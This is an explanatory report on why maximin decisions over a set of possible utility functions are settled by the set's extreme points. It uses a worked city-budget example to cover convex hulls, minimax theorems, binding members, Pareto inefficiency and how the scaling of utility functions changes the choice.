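# Why robust optimization over a set of possible values is decided at the edge of the set

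## What does it mean to optimize over a set of possible values?

Robust optimization is a method for making decisions when some of the numbers in a problem are unknown. The planner chooses a set of values those numbers might take, finds each plan's worst result over that set, and picks the plan whose worst result is best. Mondal and Ojha (2025), in *Solution of Robust Linear Optimization Problems*, trace the idea to a worst-case model that Soyster proposed in the early 1970s, and credit Ben-Tal and co-workers with the breakthrough of the mid-1990s.

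The unknown numbers are usually facts about the world, such as next year's demand for a product. But a hospital may know exactly how each appointment schedule would affect waiting times and overtime, and still not know how much extra waiting it should accept to avoid an hour of overtime. Wu and Xu (2022), in *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent*, distinguish between being unsure of one's beliefs about the world and being unsure of one's tastes, and robust optimization over values deals with the latter.

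### Options and the functions that score them

Suppose a city has 10 units of money to divide among health, schools and parks. An option is anything the city can bring about, written as a list of amounts of the features that may matter. The option (7, 3, 0) puts seven units into health, three into schools and none into parks. The feasible set contains all available options, which here means every way of dividing 10 units or fewer among the three.

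A utility function is a rule that scores options. The simplest sort is a list of weights, one for each feature. If the weights are u = (u₁, u₂, u₃) and the option is x = (x₁, x₂, x₃), the score is

u·x = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + u₃x₃.

A rule of this sort is linear, so the tenth unit of health spending adds as much to the score as the first. This is a crude picture of a health budget, but researchers who try to find out what people want use such rules because they are easy to estimate and optimize. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) call the assumption standard in their field and consider policies with ten or twenty features.

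The more general reason for working with utility functions is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) restate it in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*: if a person's preferences among risky prospects satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), then there is a utility function for which the person always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. The axiom to note is completeness, which requires that, for every pair of prospects, the person either prefer one or be indifferent between them.

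If a city knew its own weights, it would simply spend everything on the feature with the largest weight.

### Why anyone would hold a set

In practice, cities do not know their weights. Haskell, Huang and Xu (2018), in *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions*, give three common reasons. When options have several features, it is often unclear how much a gain in one should count given the levels of the others. A group that must decide together may not agree. The analyst may have seen the person make only a handful of choices, too few to determine a function that describes their preferences. Wu and Xu add, from older work in psychology, that people find such comparisons hard to make.

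Preferences can also be incomplete. Someone may be unable to rank a new clinic against a new school, and still be unable to rank them after the builder adds a free classroom to the school. An indifferent person would choose the improved school, so this person is not indifferent. No single utility function describes this person's preferences, because it would score both buildings and so rank them. A set of functions can describe them if the person prefers one option to another when every function in the set scores it higher, and otherwise has no settled preference.

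The planner writes down a value set U, whose members are the utility functions the planner treats as acceptable descriptions of what matters. What the set means depends on why the planner needed it. If the planner has too little evidence, one member is correct and more questions would help to find it. If residents disagree, several members may each correctly describe what matters to some of them. If preferences are incomplete, there may be nothing more to find by asking questions.

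Much of the theory assumes that evidence is thin and that the true utility function lies in the value set, a condition this report calls coverage. Chen and colleagues assume coverage at the outset. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes the slightly weaker assumption that the true function lies in the set "with high likelihood".

### The maximin rule

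Suppose the city's value set has two members, each a list of weights on health, schools and parks, in that order. Member A is (1, 0.2, 0), which puts most of the weight on health, and member B is (0.2, 1, 0), which puts most of it on schools. The weights in each list add up to 1.2, so neither member has larger weights overall.

The maximin rule tells the city to choose the option whose lowest score across the value set is highest. Written out, with X for the feasible set, the rule is

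max over x in X of ( min over u in U of u·x ).

The inner part is the guaranteed value of an option, W(x), which is the lowest score the option gets from any member of the set. The planner computes W(x) for each option and picks the one with the largest W(x).

| Option (health, schools, parks) | Score from A | Score from B | Guaranteed value W(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| (7, 3, 0) | 7.6 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
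| (5, 5, 0) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (4, 4, 2) | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| (0, 0, 10) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximin choice is (5, 5, 0), with a guaranteed value of 6. No option does better, because the two scores always sum to 1.2 times the money spent on health and schools together, and that sum is at most 12. The lower score is at most half the sum, so W(x) is at most 6. Only an even split of all ten units between health and schools reaches 6.

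If coverage holds, this rule guarantees that the true score of the chosen option is at least W(x), because W(x) is the minimum over a set of functions that includes the true one. To get this guarantee, the city may have to give up a higher score. If A turns out to be the true function, the city has scored 6 when it could have scored 10.

Optimizing for the worst case tends to mean giving up more as the set grows, because adding a member can lower an option's guaranteed value or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. For this reason, Chen and colleagues warn that worst-case decisions may be too conservative when the set is large, and much of their field is about asking questions that shrink the set quickly.

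### Mixtures come free

A set is convex when it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A solid ball is convex and a crescent is not. The city's value set, as it stands, consists of two separate points, so it isn't convex either. To make it convex the city would have to add every mixture of A and B, meaning every list of weights of the form

m = tA + (1 − t)B, with t between 0 and 1.

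Setting t to one quarter, for instance, gives the weights (0.4, 0.8, 0). There are infinitely many such mixtures, and one might expect so many new members to make the rule far more cautious. They make no difference at all. The score of an option under a mixture is the same mixture of its scores under A and B:

m·x = t(A·x) + (1 − t)(B·x).

An option's score under a mixture of A and B is a weighted average of its scores under A and B, so it cannot fall below the lower of the two. For example, the option (7, 3, 0) scores 7.6 under A, 4.4 under B and 5.2 under the mixture (0.4, 0.8, 0), so its guaranteed value is still 4.4. The same holds for every option and every mixture, including mixtures of mixtures, so adding mixtures to the set changes neither W(x) nor the choice.

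The argument would hold for curved utility functions as well as linear ones, because a mixture of two functions gives each option the same mixture of their scores.

The same fact holds more generally in robust optimization. The city can restate its problem as finding the largest number g such that some option x satisfies u·x ≥ g for every u in U, which turns the uncertain objective into an uncertain constraint. According to a proposition in *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020), replacing the set with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, doesn't change which options satisfy such a constraint. Mondal and Ojha use the closed convex hull, which also includes the limit points, to explain why assuming a convex set is no real restriction. Value sets are also often convex already. In the models of Wu, Zhang and colleagues, each answer a person gives becomes a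 linear inequality on the utility function, and the functions that satisfy a list of linear inequalities form a convex set.

Adding a mixture to the set is harmless, but replacing the set's members with a mixture can change the decision. If the city kept only the average of A and B, (0.6, 0.6, 0), every way of dividing the ten units between health and schools would score 6. The city would then have no reason to avoid (10, 0, 0), which scores 2 under B.

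### Preference robust optimization

The maximin rule over utility functions is an established technique called preference robust optimization. An analyst builds a set of utility functions from a person's answers and then plans for the worst member of that set. Researchers in this field usually call the set an "ambiguity set". Chen and colleagues trace the approach to work by Maccheroni, who derived the conditions under which a decision maker's behaviour amounts to judging each prospect by the worst of several utilities. Armbruster and Delage later turned it into an optimization method. They objected to the older practice of fitting one utility curve to a person's answers and treating it as the truth, when nearby curves would fit just as well.

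The procedure of Vayanos and colleagues is a good specimen. The analyst starts with a broad set of weights, for example all lists of non-negative weights that add up to one. The person then answers a moderate number of questions, around ten in a typical survey, each of the form "do you prefer this policy or that one?", and each answer rules out part of the set. At the end the system recommends the policy with the highest guaranteed value over whatever remains. (They also study a variant based on regret.)

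Vayanos and colleagues' leading case is housing in Los Angeles, where by their figures more than 66,000 people were homeless on any given night and 22,769 housing units had become available over a year. Officials at the city's homeless services authority could choose between two allocation policies but had great difficulty stating a full set of priorities. Vayanos and colleagues used historical data to generate candidate policies that differed in fairness, efficiency and ease of interpretation, and showed how the method could draw out how an agency values those features. This was a demonstration, and nobody has yet used the method to allocate housing.

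The same holds for most published applications. Haskell and colleagues tried their version on a homeland security budget, a problem similar to the city's. Chen and colleagues ran numerical tests of a robo-advisor, an automated investment adviser that questions its user and then proposes a portfolio. In *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026), a seller of wireless headsets uses the remaining set of weights to choose a cautious price for each customer.

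Optimizing for the worst case over a set of plausible weights can lead to a different decision than optimizing for their average. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, compared the two approaches in hospital planning, using weights from AI agents that played the parts of hospital stakeholders. For an outpatient clinic, the agents rated the importance of patient waiting, provider idle time and provider overtime from 1 to 9. For an emergency department, they chose between pairs of configurations that traded waiting time against the opening hours of a minor injuries unit. The researchers then solved each planning problem once with the average weights and once for the worst case over a set of weights. The two solutions differed in 10 of 16 comparisons for the clinic and in 5 of 6 for the emergency department. This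 suggests that the choice between an average and a worst case often affects the decision, although the counts don't show which decisions were better for patients.

### Goodhart's law

Any utility function that a planner writes down is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. A proxy can stop tracking what people want once the planner optimizes for it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in Britain, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts such failures into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

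The type that matters most for a planner who maximizes is extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy fails because optimization reaches extreme cases where its usual link to the goal no longer holds. *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research group, gives an example from basketball. Taller people tend to be better at the sport, but a scout who selected for height alone from everyone who ever lived would have signed Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record. Wadlow was 2.72 metres tall because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet.

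The city can make the same mistake. Suppose it settled on member A after asking residents about ordinary budgets, which all gave something to health, schools and parks. Maximizing A sends all ten units to health. The city never asked residents about a budget with nothing for schools or parks, so A's weights may be badly wrong for that budget.

Adding B to the set moves the maximin choice from (10, 0, 0) to the even split (5, 5, 0). This seems to help, but parks still get nothing because both members put zero weight on them, and somebody had to choose the members using the same sort of limited evidence that produced A. Why does the choice stay at (5, 5, 0) when the convex version of the set contains infinitely many members besides A and B? And does a value set fail in the same way as a single proxy when a planner optimizes hard against it?

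## Why does the edge of the set decide, and not its middle?

Adding mixtures to a value set doesn't change any option's guaranteed value, so a planner who starts with a convex set can delete every member that is a mixture of two others without changing those values either. The remaining members are the set's extreme points. For a line segment these are the two ends, for a polygon the corners, and for a ball the whole surface.

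### The lowest score is at an extreme point

Fix an option x and let the weights vary. Take any member m of a closed and bounded convex set. With finitely many features, m is a mixture of extreme points e₁, …, eₖ in shares t₁, …, tₖ that add up to one, so

m·x = t₁(e₁·x) + … + tₖ(eₖ·x).

The right-hand side is an average, and an average can't be lower than its lowest entry, so at least one of those extreme points gives x a score no higher than m does. In 1958 Heinz Bauer published the general result, now known as Bauer's principle, that a continuous concave function on a closed and bounded convex set reaches its minimum at an extreme point. Linear functions are concave, so the principle covers them too.

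If the set has some thickness in every direction, members in its interior don't even tie for the lowest score of any option x other than (0, 0, 0). For any interior member u and a small enough positive ε, the weights u − εx are also in the set, and they score x lower by ε(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²).

The proof needs scores that are linear in the weights, and it treats implausible members of the set the same as plausible ones. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), a paper on training language models, looks for the model behaviour whose lowest score is highest over a class of reward functions, which play the part of utility functions. But it adds to each score a convex term that grows as the reward function fits the data on human preferences less well, so the lowest total can lie inside the set. For example, every mixture tA + (1 − t)B gives the budget (5, 5, 0) a score of 6. If the planner adds (t − ½)²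 to each score, the lowest total is at t = ½, midway between A and B. The plain maximin rule has no such term, and the extreme points determine every guaranteed value.

### The utility function behind the choice

We can picture the problem as a game in which the city picks a budget and an opponent picks a member of the value set to make the score as low as possible. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) uses the same picture for decisions made over time, partly because it makes counterexamples easier to construct.

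The best the city can get is the maximin value if the opponent moves second. If the opponent has to move first, the city sees the weights before it spends anything, so it can do at least as well, and in some problems much better. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* gives an example in which someone must cover two unknown amounts whose squares add up to at most 1. Someone who sets the cover aside beforehand needs 1 for each amount, or 2 in all, but never needs more than √2, about 1.41, if they see the amounts first.

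In 1928 von Neumann proved that for a large class of games the order makes no difference. Each player has a finite list of actions and may choose among them by lottery, and one player wins what the other loses. *Patience of Matrix Games* (2012) writes the theorem as

v = max over x ( min over y of xᵀPy ) = min over y ( max over x of xᵀPy ),

where P is the table of payoffs and x and y are the two players' lotteries. Later versions replace the lotteries with any closed, bounded and convex sets, and the city's problem fits them once its value set includes the mixtures:

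max over x in X ( min over u in U of u·x ) = min over u in U ( max over x in X of u·x ).

Call the common value W\*. Let x\* be the maximin choice, and let u\* be the member that an opponent moving first would pick. Then

W\* = W(x\*) ≤ u\*·x\* ≤ max over x of u\*·x = W\*.

The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal too. Therefore x\* scores no lower under any member of the set than under u\*, and no option scores higher than x\* under u\*. In game theory, this makes x\* a best reply to u\*. A planner who maximized u\* without using robust optimization could have chosen the same budget.

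Maximizing u\* may not give the maximin choice. For the set with ends A and B, u\* is their average, (0.6, 0.6, 0), which gives (10, 0, 0) the same score as the even split. Both are best replies to u\*, so a planner who maximizes u\* could pick either. Maximizing u\* is only guaranteed to give the maximin choice if u\* has a single best reply.

The theorem also needs a convex feasible set. Suppose the city can fund only one of two indivisible projects, so its options are (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0). Each has a guaranteed value of 2, yet an opponent who moves first can't keep the city's score below 6, so no member of the value set can serve as u\*. Tossing a coin between the projects raises the guaranteed expected score to 6, because the expected score is 6 under both A and B.

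AI systems often have this freedom to randomize. In *Sail into the Headwind*, a language model's policy (its rule for responding) assigns probabilities to possible responses, so a mixture of two policies is also a policy. The paper uses Fan's 1953 minimax theorem to show that, under regularity conditions on the reward functions, the policy that is best for the worst-case reward also solves the maximin problem. Neural networks are harder to handle because averaging two networks' internal parameters does not average their behaviour. *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids this problem for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The paper uses the fact that the policies earning at least a given reward form one connected set to prove the minimax equality against a convex set of rewards, both for policies stored as tables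 and for those computed by a neural network.

### When the worst case lies in the middle

The worst case (0.6, 0.6, 0) is the exact midpoint between A and B, which looks awkward for the claim that the edge decides.

Suppose u\* lies in the interior of the value set. (For a set as thin as a segment, the interior is everything between the two ends.) Then the line from any other member v to u\* can be extended slightly past u\* to another member v′. Since u\* is a mixture of v and v′, the score u\*·x\* is a weighted average of v·x\* and v′·x\*. Neither of those can be lower than u\*·x\*, so both must equal it. This holds for any v, so x\* has the same score under every member of the set.

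The worst case for the chosen option lies on the boundary of the set unless every member gives that option the same score, in which case it may lie inside.

Matching pennies is the classic case of agreement. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. If the first player shows heads with probability p, the option is (p, 1 − p). An opponent who shows heads corresponds to the weights (1, −1), and one who shows tails to (−1, 1). The first player's expected winnings are 2p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. The lower of the two is highest at p = ½, where both are zero. The worst-case opponent also mixes evenly, which gives the weights (0, 0), the centre of the set. But the result doesn't depend on the centre, because the first player would still choose p = ½ if the opponent could only play pure heads or pure tails.

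In practice, too, an option can score the same under every member of the set. Vayanos and colleagues start with all non-negative weights that add up to one, which form a triangle. The maximin division of the city's ten units gives each feature 3⅓. That budget scores 3⅓ under every member, and the worst case is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the centre of the triangle. This can happen because the triangle is flat. In a set with thickness in every direction, only (0, 0, 0) scores the same under every member.

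Even on the boundary, u\* may be a mixture of several extreme points rather than a single one. Those extreme points must then all give x\* the same score. Their scores average to u\*·x\*, which is the lowest score in the set, so if one were higher, another would have to be below the minimum. For example, A and B each give (5, 5, 0) a score of 6, and u\* is half of each.

### Extreme weights can produce a moderate budget

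The edge of the value set determines which outcome is chosen, but that outcome need not lie at the edge of the feasible set.

A single linear utility function pushes a planner to extremes. By the fundamental theorem of linear programming, such a function has an optimum at a corner of the feasible set. The city's feasible set has four corners. One is spending nothing, and each of the other three puts all ten units into one feature. Maximizing A gives (10, 0, 0), and maximizing B gives (0, 10, 0). Maximin over A and B gives the budget midway between those two budgets.

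Let s be the amount for schools, with the rest going to health. The score from A is 10 − 0.8s, which falls as s grows, and the score from B is 2 + 0.8s, which rises. The guaranteed value is the lower of the two scores, so it rises until they are equal at s = 5 and then falls. The budget is moderate because changing s has opposite effects on the scores from the two extreme members of the set. Changing the amount for parks doesn't have opposite effects on them, so the budget for parks is as extreme as it can be.

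### Adding a doubtful member

Suppose someone on the council proposes a third list of weights, C = (0, 0.5, 0), which gives health no weight and schools half as much weight as B does. Nobody is very confident in C or able to rule it out, so the planner includes it to be safe.

| Option | A | B | C | Guaranteed value without C | Guaranteed value with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
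| (5, 5, 0) | 6 | 6 | 2.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| (2.31, 7.69, 0) | 3.85 | 8.15 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| (0, 10, 0) | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The even split now guarantees only 2.5. The city does best where the scores from A and C are equal, which means 10 − 0.8s = 0.5s, or s ≈ 7.69. The choice moves to (2.31, 7.69, 0), and the guarantee drops from 6 to 3.85. The worst-case utility function is now 0.385 of A plus 0.615 of C, or (0.385, 0.385, 0). No budget scores more than 3.85 under those weights, so the city can't guarantee more.

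The council trusts C least of all the members, but C makes up more than 60 per cent of the worst case. This is partly because C's weights are small, since multiplying them all by a constant would change the choice again. Including C lowers the city's score by over a third if A is right, and happens to raise it from 6 to 8.15 if B is right.

The new budget scores 8.15 under B, far above the guarantee, so deleting B from the set would not change the chosen budget. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* recommends a common algorithm that solves the problem with only a few members of the set, adds the member under which the resulting choice scores lowest, and solves again. Starting from A alone, the city chooses (10, 0, 0). That budget scores lowest under C, so the planner adds C and gets (2.31, 7.69, 0). This budget scores at least 3.85 under every member, so the procedure stops without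 ever adding B. The method is attractive because a set can have so many extreme points. If each weight can lie anywhere between a low and a high value, ten features give 1,024 corners and twenty give more than a million, most of them redundant.

### How many members can matter?

A member is binding if it gives the chosen option its lowest score and removing it would change the choice. *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) draws the same distinction for constraints. A constraint whose removal changes the solution is always tight, but removing a tight constraint may leave the solution unchanged. For instance, if the planner adds the average (0.6, 0.6, 0) to A and B, it ties with them for the lowest score at (5, 5, 0), but removing it would not change the choice.

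The definition breaks down if a clerk enters A twice. Removing either copy leaves the other in place, so neither copy is binding, even though A affects the choice. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) deals with this by calling a problem non-degenerate only if the binding members alone reproduce the full solution, which they don't when A appears twice.

The maximum number of binding members doesn't depend on the size of the set. The search for the largest guarantee g has one constraint for each member, u·x ≥ g, and d + 1 unknowns: the amounts of the d features and g itself. Calafiore and Campi proved in 2005 that a convex problem has at most as many binding constraints as unknowns, so at most d + 1 members can bind. For the city, at most four can bind, however many extreme points its value set has.

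The worst-case function u\* also shows where the number of binding members comes from. By a theorem of Constantin Carathéodory, any point in the convex hull of a set in d dimensions is a mixture of at most d + 1 points of that set, so u\* is a mixture of at most d + 1 extreme points. A planner who kept only those members could still guarantee no more than W\*, since no option scores higher than W\* under u\*. If the feasible set isn't convex, for example because projects come only in whole units, more members can bind.

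When the decision is a single quantity, at most two scenarios determine the minimax solution, and sometimes one is enough. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (2016) studies energy planning, where the planner considers a handful of future scenarios, each with its own cost curve. In its example, the decision can be any number on a line, and two of the five scenarios determine the solution. The other three cost curves can change shape, within limits, without changing the number the planner chooses.

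Having so few binding members is worrying if one of them is C, but reassuring if the members are a random sample. Suppose the city surveys 99 randomly chosen residents, finds a list of weights for each, and applies the maximin rule to all 99 lists. If a hundredth resident, drawn in the same way, would score the chosen budget below its guaranteed value, then adding that resident to the set would change the choice, so the resident would be one of the binding members among the hundred. At most four of the hundred can bind, and each of the hundred is equally likely to have been drawn last. The probability that the hundredth resident would score the budget below its guaranteed value is therefore at most 4 per cent, provided that the maximin choice is unique.

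Scenario optimization, which works with sampled cases, bases its guarantees on this kind of reasoning. *Scen-Opt* (2026), which describes a software toolbox for such problems, calls the size of the smallest group of scenarios that determines the solution its "complexity". The theory uses this size to bound the risk that a new scenario will make the choice inappropriate, and it needs no extra samples or knowledge of the underlying probabilities. These guarantees don't apply to a council whose members, A, B and C, came from a discussion, because they are not a random sample.

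### Small changes

How much does it matter if the planner gets a weight slightly wrong? That depends almost entirely on whose weight it is.

Danskin's theorem, from J. M. Danskin's 1967 book on max-min problems in weapons allocation, describes how the minimum (or maximum) of several functions changes. The minimum changes at the same rate as whichever function is currently lowest, and the functions above it have no effect. Where several functions tie for lowest, the rate depends on the direction in which the input moves.

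In the city's problem, a small change to C changes the best guarantee by C's share of the worst case times the change in C's score for the chosen budget. If C's weight on schools rises from 0.5 to 0.51, the formula gives a gain of 0.615 × 0.01 × 7.69, or about 0.047. Solving the problem again gives the same gain, with the guarantee rising from 3.846 to 3.893, while the amount for schools falls slightly from 7.69 to 7.63.

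The same change to B has no effect. B's weight on schools could fall from 1 to 0.44 before the choice began to move, because only then does B's score for the chosen budget drop to 3.85. Within that range, a more accurate estimate of B would not change the council's budget.

Pang (2018) reaches a similar result in *First Order Dependence on Uncertainty Sets in Robust Optimization*, but starts with a problem whose numbers are all known. Pang surrounds those numbers with a small uncertainty set and works out how the best solution moves as the set grows. The calculation uses only the constraints that were already tight at the original solution, and for each of them, only the largest deviation that the set allows.

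### A small change that flips the choice

The guarantee always moves smoothly as the weights change, but the choice can jump.

Suppose a planner has a budget of 10 to spend on two goods. The first has a weight of 1, and the second has an unknown weight w, which the planner believes is between 0.9 and 3. Whatever the planner buys, the score is lowest at w = 0.9, so the guaranteed value is x₁ + 0.9x₂, and the whole budget goes to the first good. If the lower limit were 1.1 instead, the guaranteed value would be x₁ + 1.1x₂, and the whole budget would go to the second good.

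The midpoint of the range rose from 1.95 to 2.05. At both midpoints, the second good is worth about twice as much as the first, so a planner who used the midpoint would have bought the second good both times. The upper limit is also irrelevant to the cautious planner's choice, whether it is 3 or 300. If w is really 1.95, the cautious planner with the wider range scores 10, when the second good would have scored 19.5. The switch barely changes the guarantee, which stays at 10 until the lower limit reaches 1 and then rises to 11.

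Unlike A and B, the extreme members here don't conflict. The same member gives the lowest score for every option, so maximin simply maximizes that member's score, and the outcome is a corner of the feasible set. Whether maximin leads to a compromise depends on whether the binding members conflict.

*Introduction to Robust Optimization*, a Stanford lecture by Iancu (2024), gives a larger example from Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in which the unknown numbers are investment returns. An investor can hold cash, which returns 5 per cent, or any of 199 risky assets. Each risky asset has a higher average return than cash, up to 35 per cent, but loses money at the bottom of its range. If the investor guards against every asset being at the bottom of its range at once, the robust choice is to keep everything in cash, regardless of the 199 averages.

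### Wasteful maximin choices

The rule compares options only by their lowest scores, so it ranks two options equally if their lowest scores are the same, even if one is plainly better.

With the starting set of Vayanos and colleagues, the city splits its money equally. Suppose residents now answer one question, and the answer implies that a unit for health is worth at least as much as a unit for schools. The remaining set is a smaller triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The equal split still guarantees 3⅓, and no budget guarantees more, even though the city now knows that moving money from schools to health can never do harm.

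| Option | (1, 0, 0) | (½, ½, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3⅓, 3⅓, 3⅓) | 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 3⅓ |
| (6⅔, 0, 3⅓) | 6⅔ | 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 3⅓ |

The second budget is at least as good as the first under every member of the set and twice as good under one. Economists would say it Pareto-dominates the first, but the maximin rule permits either.

Iancu and Trichakis (2014) first raised this problem for robust optimization in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, and illustrated it with portfolio, inventory and project-management problems. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* adds cases from power markets and calls the inefficiency "not a contrived phenomenon". *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues, 2020) states that robust problems in practice usually have several solutions that are equally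 good in the worst case but can differ a great deal in other cases.

Their leading example is radiotherapy in two sessions. Each of two parts of a tumour needs a total dose of between 50 and 60, and the doctors learn the exact figures only after the first session. The dose in each session must be between 20 and 40, and healthy tissue absorbs a fixed fraction of the total. In the worst case the patient needs 60, and first doses of 25 and 35 work equally well. But if both parts turn out to need only 50, doctors who gave 25 first can stop at exactly 50, while those who gave 35 must reach at least 55 because the second dose can't be below 20. The healthy tissue then absorbs its share of the extra 5 for no benefit. A first dose of 35 is therefore never better than 25, but a planner who considered only the worst case would have no reason to avoid it.

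The remedy does use the middle of the set. Iancu and Trichakis showed that if the planner picks, from all the maximin choices, the one that scores highest under some interior member, no other option dominates it. This works because an interior member is a mixture that includes every extreme point, so an option that does better under one extreme point and no worse under the others also scores higher under the interior member. For the city, every interior member of the smaller triangle puts more weight on health than on schools, and so leads to (6⅔, 0, 3⅓). A corner may not be enough, because the two budgets tie under (0, 0, 1), which puts all the weight on parks.

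The average of two undominated maximin choices can itself be dominated. One of Iancu's examples has four features, and each extreme member of the set of possible values puts all its weight on one of them, so an option's guaranteed value is the smallest of its four amounts. The feasible set caps the first feature at 1, so the guarantee can't exceed 1. The options (1, 2, 4, 1) and (1, 4, 2, 1) are both undominated maximin choices. Their average, (1, 3, 3, 1), is also a maximin choice, but the feasible option (1, 3, 3, 2) dominates it.

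When some maximin choices are dominated, every choice in the interior of the maximin set is dominated, and interior-point solvers tend to return one of these interior choices. The older simplex method returns corners, so Iancu considers it better for robust problems.

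## How do scale and zero point decide which member binds?

C had a large effect on the city's budget partly because its weights are small, but larger weights could represent the same preferences. As Chen and colleagues note, preferences determine a utility function only up to a positive linear transformation. If u represents someone's preferences, so does au + b for any positive number a and any number b, because both functions rank all options, and all gambles over them, in the same order.

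Someone who maximizes a single function can ignore a and b, but they matter under the maximin rule because it compares scores from different functions. Picking the lowest raw score is like calling a 20°C room colder than a 60°F room because 20 is the lower number, when the 20°C room is warmer.

### The same preferences, different budgets

The scoring rule C = (0, 0.5, 0) ranks budgets by how much they give to schools. Many other scoring rules produce the same ranking, but the city's choice depends on which one the planner happens to write down. In the table, s is the amount for schools, and A and B are unchanged.

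| Version of C | Score from C | Maximin choice | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As proposed | 0.5s | (2.31, 7.69, 0) | 3.85 |
| Doubled | s | (4.44, 5.56, 0) | 5.56 |
| With 5 added | 0.5s + 5 | (5, 5, 0) | 6 |
| Multiplied by 0.4 | 0.2s | (0, 10, 0) | 2 |

After the doubling, A and C give equal scores where 10 − 0.8s = s, or s ≈ 5.56, and C's share of the worst-case utility function falls from 62 to 44 per cent. Adding 5 to C instead raises its score for the even split to 7.5, above the 6 that A and B give, so C no longer binds. The planner can get any school budget from 10 down to 5 by multiplying C by a number between 0.4 and 2.4.

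Allowing mixtures of A and C doesn't solve the problem. For each mixture of A and C, some mixture of A and the doubled C gives the same rate of exchange between health and schools, so doubling C doesn't change which preferences the convex set contains. Two planners could agree on which preferences are acceptable and still choose different budgets if one of them doubles C.

Multiplying every member by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change the planner's choice. The planner only has to settle how the members' units and zero points compare with one another.

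### Scores from 0 to 1

Researchers in preference robust optimization usually score the worst possible outcome 0 and the best 1. Liu, Chen and Xu (2021), in *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, do this for outcomes between two known limits, and remark that it "does not affect the utility preferences". This is true of each utility function on its own, but a different convention could change the maximin choice.

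In the city, spending nothing scores 0 under every member. The highest possible score is 10 under A and B, but 5 under C. Dividing each member's scores by its highest score therefore doubles C relative to the other two, and the city chooses (4.44, 5.56, 0).

This makes the choice depend on options that the city rejects. Suppose a foundation offers to give schools 16 units if the city spends nothing on health or parks. The new option, (0, 16, 0), raises the best score to 16 under B and 8 under C, so the planner has to rescale both. The offer's lowest rescaled score is 0.32, from A, so the city turns it down. But the maximin choice among the old budgets is now (2.98, 7.02, 0), with a lowest score of 0.44, and almost 1.5 units have moved from health to schools.

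When utility functions are lists of weights, planners can also standardize the weights themselves. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses two methods, one that scales the weights to add up to 1 and one that scales the weight vector to length 1. The methods are interchangeable in the paper because its goal is to learn how people rank outcomes, and neither method changes a ranking. But the method does change the city's maximin choice, which is (5, 5, 0) under the first and (4.50, 5.50, 0) under the second.

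The 0–1 convention can also lead a cautious rule to choose a risky option. Suppose prizes range from $0 to $100 and there are two utility functions, v(x) = x/100 and w(x) = √(x/100). Both run from 0 to 1. Someone with v is risk-neutral, and someone with w is risk-averse. The planner must choose between $36 for certain and a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing.

| Option | v | w | Lower of v and w | 2w − 1 | Lower of v and 2w − 1 |
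|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for $100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $36 for certain | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Using v and w, the planner takes the coin toss. The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than the number, so w never gives a lower score than v, and v alone determines every guaranteed value. The planner included w to guard against taking too much risk, but it has no effect. The same happens whenever one member is more risk-averse than another and both run from 0 to 1.

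The function 2w − 1 represents the same preferences as w, but it never exceeds v. With this version in the set, the risk-averse member determines every guaranteed value, and the planner takes the $36.

### Counting in dollars

One way to avoid the problem is to convert each gamble's score into its certainty equivalent, the sure amount of money that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble, before comparing. For the coin toss, the certainty equivalent is $50 under v and $25 under w. It is still $25 under 2w − 1, because multiplying a function by a positive number and adding a constant changes the scores of the gamble and the sure amount in the same way.

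Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, build a theory of choice on this. A person has a set of utility functions over money, works out the certainty equivalent of each gamble under every function, and values the gamble at the smallest. In symbols, the value of a gamble p is

V(p) = min over v in the set of v⁻¹(E[v(p)]),

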